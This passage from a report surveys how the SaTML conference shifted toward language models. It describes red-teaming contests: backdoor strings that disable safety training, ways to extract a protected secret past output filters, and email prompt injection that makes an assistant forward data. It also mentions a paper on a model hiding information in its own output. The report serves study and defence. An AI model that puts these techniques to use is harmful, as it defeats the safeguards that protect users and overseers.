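1. **Altered features.** The detector sees an app as a list of about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission. The attack changes up to 25, 50 or 100 of them, guided by the detector's confidence scores. The winner is the detector that still finds the most malware after 100 changes.
2. **Altered apps.** The attack changes the app itself, and the app must still work. This is more realistic, because a list of features altered on paper may not match any working app. However, the attacker in this track knows nothing about the detector.
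3. **Drift over time.** The detector learns from apps from 2017 to 2019 and then has to classify apps from four later periods up to 2022. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, counts both missed malware and false alarms.

The first two tracks allowed a detector to wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless apps. Without this limit, a detector could win by labeling every app as malware.

DeepTrust, by three researchers at Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, won the first track. The table shows the results reported in *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025). The organisers' baselines were DREBIN, a well-known detector from 2014, and SecSVM, a version of DREBIN designed to resist attacks. C-PCT was another entry. The figures are the share of malware each detector found, except for the drift score.

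| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | App altered | Drift score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepTrust | 78% | 43% | 20% | 78% | 0.78 |
| SecSVM | 75% | 15% | 5% | 12% | 0.77 |
| DREBIN | 77% | 0.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.79 |
| C-PCT | 60% | 5% | 0.2% | 36% | 0.62 |

Without an attack, DeepTrust was barely better than DREBIN, a much simpler method that was over ten years old. Under attack, it did much better than DREBIN, which missed nearly all malware after 25 changes. But DeepTrust still missed four out of five malicious apps after 100 changes.

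DeepTrust uses two neural networks, both trained on altered malware, one more intensively than the other. An app counts as malware if the intensively trained network gives it a malware score of at least 0.78. Otherwise the app goes to the second network. If that network finds no malware, a separate check for unusual apps determines whether to use its result or the first network's score. This design is meant to hinder attackers who change an app step by step to lower its score, because they don't know which network is producing the score, and changes that work against one network may not work against the other.

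Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested this idea separately. A hardened network detected 31% of malware after 25 changes. Combining it with an ordinary network in sequence raised this to 40%, while averaging the two networks' scores lowered it to 21%. After 100 changes, the sequence raised detection only from 10% to 10.6%. The researchers didn't enforce the limit on false alarms in these tests, and the sequence produced more false alarms than the hardened network alone.

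Much of the final system's strength seems to come from its training. DeepTrust's first network on its own found 47% of malware after 25 changes, more than the whole system did, and 12% after 100 changes, compared with 20% for the whole system. But the network would not have qualified because it wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless apps. The attack in the first track wasn't designed specifically for DeepTrust. Someone who could study DeepTrust for weak points, as LLMail-Inject's participants could with the defences they faced, might get past it more often.

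DeepTrust lost less than one percentage point on altered apps, which looks almost too good. It was not an official entrant in that track, and C-PCT had the best official score, at 36%. DREBIN came first on drift and DeepTrust second, so hardening DeepTrust reduced its accuracy on newer apps only a little. However, the field was small, with only three methods besides the baselines meeting the 1% limit in the first track.

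## Did the conference shift toward language models and agents?

Language models took up a larger share of SaTML's papers over time, from none of 40 in 2023 to 3 of 34 in 2024 and 5 of the 21 on the opening day in 2026. The 2025 share is uncertain. Few papers in any year covered agents, but agents became central to the competitions.

### Counting the papers

A paper counts as a language model paper if its main subject is a language model, judging by the title and, where available, the abstract or talk announcement. Papers that only use a language model as a tool don't count. The last column shows how many of the language model papers are about agents or tool use.

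IEEE (2023) and IEEE (2024) published full contents lists for the first two editions. The 2025 row covers only the 23 talks from sessions 8 to 14 that IEEE announced in its feed, and the 2026 row covers only the first of the three days in SaTML's *Program*.

| Edition | Papers counted | On language models | Including borderline papers | On agents or tool use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 40 (all) | 0 | 1 (3%) | 0 |
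| 2024 | 34 (all) | 3 (9%) | 7 (21%) | 0 |
| 2025 | 23 (sessions 8–14) | 0 | 2 (9%) | 0 |
| 2026 | 21 (first day) | 5 (24%) | 6 (29%) | 1 (5%) |

The three papers from 2024 were about what slows language models down, how to trace their output to its sources, and how to find security holes in the code they write. The organisers put all three in the last session, on forensic analysis.

The borderline paper from 2023 generated altered sentences, so it used language models more than it studied them. In 2024, three borderline papers were about models that link images with text, and the fourth tested "superhuman" models for consistency, using a chess engine as well as a language model. One of the two borderline cases from 2025 was on CLIP, another image-text model. The other was Zachary Charles's talk on protecting everything a user contributed to the training data. The talk's announcement doesn't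 mention language models, but Charles and his colleagues had posted a preprint in 2024 on fine-tuning them with this kind of privacy. The borderline paper from 2026 was an interview study about securing generative AI in companies.

The word "agent" in a title can also mislead. The "privacy-aware agents" in a 2023 paper are people deciding whether to sell their data.

The zero for 2025 is certainly too low for the conference as a whole, because the programme had at least four papers about language models. These were TaskTracker, the papers on jailbreaks, and the paper that Imperial College London reported had won the best paper award. The earlier sessions included AI risks and membership inference, where language models were more likely to come up. The position paper on proving what a model was trained on is another borderline case, because its argument applies to any large model.

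To calculate the share, we need the total number of papers. Papers averaged about 18 pages in the 2023 proceedings and about 22 in 2024. At those lengths, the 1,026 pages of the 2025 proceedings would hold between 47 and 58 papers. Four papers would then be 7–9%, about the same as in 2024. The true share could be much higher, since the count leaves out more than half the papers.

These counts are small. If the three language model papers from the first two editions were distributed at random among all 74 papers, the chance of all three landing in 2024 would be 9%. The contrast between 2023 and 2026 is stronger. If five language model papers were distributed at random among the 61 papers from those years, the chance of all five landing among the 21 from 2026 would be about 1 in 300. However, one day of a conference isn't a random sample of its papers, as the 2025 sessions show.

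Timing also explains part of the rise. Papers for the first edition were due in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Language models then became a more common subject across machine learning, so SaTML could have followed the field without anyone planning it.

### Calls for papers and keynotes

There is little sign in the calls for papers that the organizers steered the conference toward language models and agents. The 2023 call listed much the same topics as the later ones and, like them, did not include language models. The main difference is that it listed accountability and transparency as separate topics, which the 2025 and 2026 calls did not.

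The contents list for 2023 doesn't include the keynote speakers' names, so a comparison has to start with 2024. That year's first keynote, by Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin, was already about generative AI. Jha discussed watermarks, which are hidden marks showing that a machine generated a text or image. According to Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, Jha described several ways to remove them, which makes them a poor defence against deliberate deception. He proposed using them instead to keep AI-generated data out of future training sets, where it could pass on an older model's mistakes. He also warned that someone could forge a company's watermark on a damaging article and then blame the company's model.

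Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow and doctoral student at Berkeley, gave the second keynote, on auditing AI systems. Raji argued that audits must lead to someone being held accountable and are "not just evaluations". That argument applies to hiring tools as much as to chatbots.

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London also gave a tutorial on using membership inference on whole documents to detect copyrighted material in the training data of language models. A year later, he co-authored the prizewinning critique of how researchers test membership inference attacks. On this topic, SaTML was already interested in language models before 2025.

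In comparison, the two 2025 keynotes, on measuring privacy and on trust in AI, were less specifically about language models. Judging by the keynotes alone, the conference might seem to have moved away from language models.

### The competitions from 2023 to 2025

The competitions took up language models sooner than the papers did. In 2023, participants in one contest had to extract text that the language model GPT-Neo had memorized. They received the beginnings of passages from the training data and had to get the model to continue them word for word. *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* (2023) describes the entry by Ali Al-Kaswan, Maliheh Izadi and Arie van Deursen. Microsoft also ran a membership inference contest that year, mostly on models much smaller than today's language models. That contest used the same score as MIDST did two years later.

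At least two of the 2024 contests involved language models. *Competition Report* (2024), by Javier Rando and colleagues, describes one in which participants searched for backdoors, secret strings that would switch off a model's safety training when added to any request. The organisers had planted these by poisoning several language models. Another contest that year involved finding backdoors in image classifiers.

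The second language model contest was a capture-the-flag game, a format from computer security in which the attacker has to get hold of a hidden piece of text. Edoardo Debenedetti, Javier Rando, Daniel Paleka and colleagues report on it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024). The flag was a secret in the model's standing instructions, and the contest had two phases:

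1. **Defence.** Teams tried to stop the model from revealing the secret. They could write instructions for it and add filters that checked its replies before the user saw them.
2. **Attack.** Teams chatted with the models that other teams had defended and tried to extract the secrets.

The attackers produced over 137,000 chats, and every defence failed at least once. Protecting the secret is difficult partly because the model has it in its instructions whenever it writes a reply. A filter can block the exact string, but an attacker can ask for it backwards, in code, or one letter at a time. Leaving the secret out of the instructions would be safest, but the rules didn't allow that.

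LLMail-Inject, the 2025 contest, gave the model an email tool and changed both the attacker's role and the possible harm. In the 2024 contest, the attacker was the user, who could read each reply and adjust the next message. The worst outcome was that the model revealed a secret it had been told to keep. In 2025, the attacker was a stranger who could only send an email, and the user was the victim. The harm was an action, such as forwarding a profit forecast, which a filter on the assistant's replies to the user would not necessarily detect.

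The new setup also helped defenders. In LLMail-Inject, the user's request was trustworthy and the emails were not, so defences could use the boundary between the two. That boundary is missing when the user is the attacker, because the request and the attack arrive in the same message.

This makes it hard to say whether defences improved between the two contests. Some attackers beat even the strongest defences in both, but attackers had different access in each contest, and in 2025 the organisers chose the defences themselves. Both contests do suggest that designers have to assume some attacks will get through. That matters more once the model can act, since limiting what its tools may do can still prevent harm after an injection has worked.

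LLMail-Inject was the only one of the four 2025 competitions to focus on language models, though another covered models that answer questions about documents, which are closely related. The number of language model competitions therefore didn't rise from 2024 to 2025, but their focus shifted from the information a model contains to the actions it can take.

### Munich in 2026

The fourth edition continued in that direction. SaTML's *Competitions* lists four contests:

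- **Anti-BAD** asked participants to remove backdoors from language models without seeing the training data. This is the position of anyone who downloads a finished model from the internet. The repaired model also had to remain useful.
- **AgentCTF** had participants deploy agents in simulated systems with flaws modelled on real ones from a public catalogue. Some tracks were about attacking, and others combined attack and defence.
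- **A contest on AI in space operations**, which the European Space Agency funded, had two parts. One was about spotting manipulated summaries by language models, and the other about finding hidden triggers in models that forecast spacecraft measurements.
- **PET-ARENA** was about attacks on a database that answers statistical questions while protecting the people in it.

Two of the four competitions were about language models or agents, and so was half of another. In LLMail-Inject, people attacked an assistant, while in AgentCTF the agents themselves could carry out the attacks.

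Of the five language model papers on the first day, two dealt with prompt injection. DataFilter, by Yizhu Wang, Sizhe Chen and colleagues, is a separate model that reads the user's request and the outside text, then deletes malicious instructions from the text before the main model sees it. Wang and colleagues trained it on simulated injections. Unlike TaskTracker, it doesn't need white-box access to the main model. It also removes the malicious instruction rather than just flagging it, so the assistant can still complete the user's task.

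According to its abstract, DataFilter brought attack success close to zero on several benchmarks. That result calls for some caution, because Meta SecAlign had also done well on older tests before it was tested on attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest. DataFilter would need a similar test against people who keep trying to break it.

The other prompt injection paper, BinaryShield, covers how a company's AI services can share information about an attack after one of them detects it. Privacy rules may stop a service from passing on a suspicious prompt because they prohibit sharing what users wrote. BinaryShield removes personal details, encodes the prompt's meaning as a short string of ones and zeros, and randomly flips some of them. Another service can then look for similar attacks without seeing the prompt. In tests by Waris Gill and colleagues at Microsoft, BinaryShield scored 0.94 on a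 scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, compared with 0.77 for an older method.

The remaining three papers applied familiar security questions to language models. RobustRAG protects a model that looks up passages before it answers. It splits the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group, and combines the answers. An attacker who plants a few passages can corrupt only a few of these answers, so for some questions Chong Xiang and colleagues could prove a minimum quality for the combined answer. Another paper presented attacks on fingerprints that are supposed to show who owns a model. The third argued that a model can hide information in its own output and recover it when it later reads that output.

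The interview study, which is borderline by the counting rule, draws on interviews with 20 heads of information security in Canada. Their three main worries were prompt misuse, data leaks through everyday use of assistants, and fake voices used for fraud. Few of their teams kept detailed records of prompts or of what agents did with their tools, so the others may not notice an attack like the ones in LLMail-Inject.

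### What stayed the same

Most of the programme still covered other topics. Of the 23 talks in the 2025 count, eleven were about privacy, mainly differential privacy, and four were about fairness. The other eight covered subjects including malware, car sensors, decision trees and colour perception. In Munich, 15 of the 21 papers on the first day were clearly not about language models. They included work on training a model across several organisations without pooling their data, fairness in networks of connected records, and fraud detection on the Ethereum blockchain.

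The 2026 keynotes followed the same pattern. Monika Henzinger of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria opened the conference with a talk on differential privacy for datasets that keep changing, a problem close to Rasmus Pagh's work on running counts in Copenhagen. SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists the other speakers as Moritz Hardt, Ashia Wilson and Lorenzo Cavallaro. Hardt is well known for work on fairness, and Cavallaro for work on malware detection. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) names the programme chairs as Rachel Cummings, who comes from privacy research, and Konrad Rieck, who comes from computer security.

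On balance, the evidence favours a real but moderate shift toward language models. The main evidence for it is the competitions and the growth in language model papers, from none in 2023 to nearly a quarter of the first day in 2026. However, most papers were still about privacy, fairness and robustness, and much of the language model work applied existing research questions to a new kind of model. Membership inference, backdoors and provable robustness were all established topics before 2023.

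The shift is much weaker for agents. Only one of the 118 papers in the table, DataFilter, is clearly about them. The long wait between submission and presentation may be part of the reason, since papers for Munich were due on 24 September 2025, six months before the conference. Contests can cover new topics sooner. The LLMail-Inject contest started more than two months after the paper deadline for Copenhagen and had winners before the conference began.
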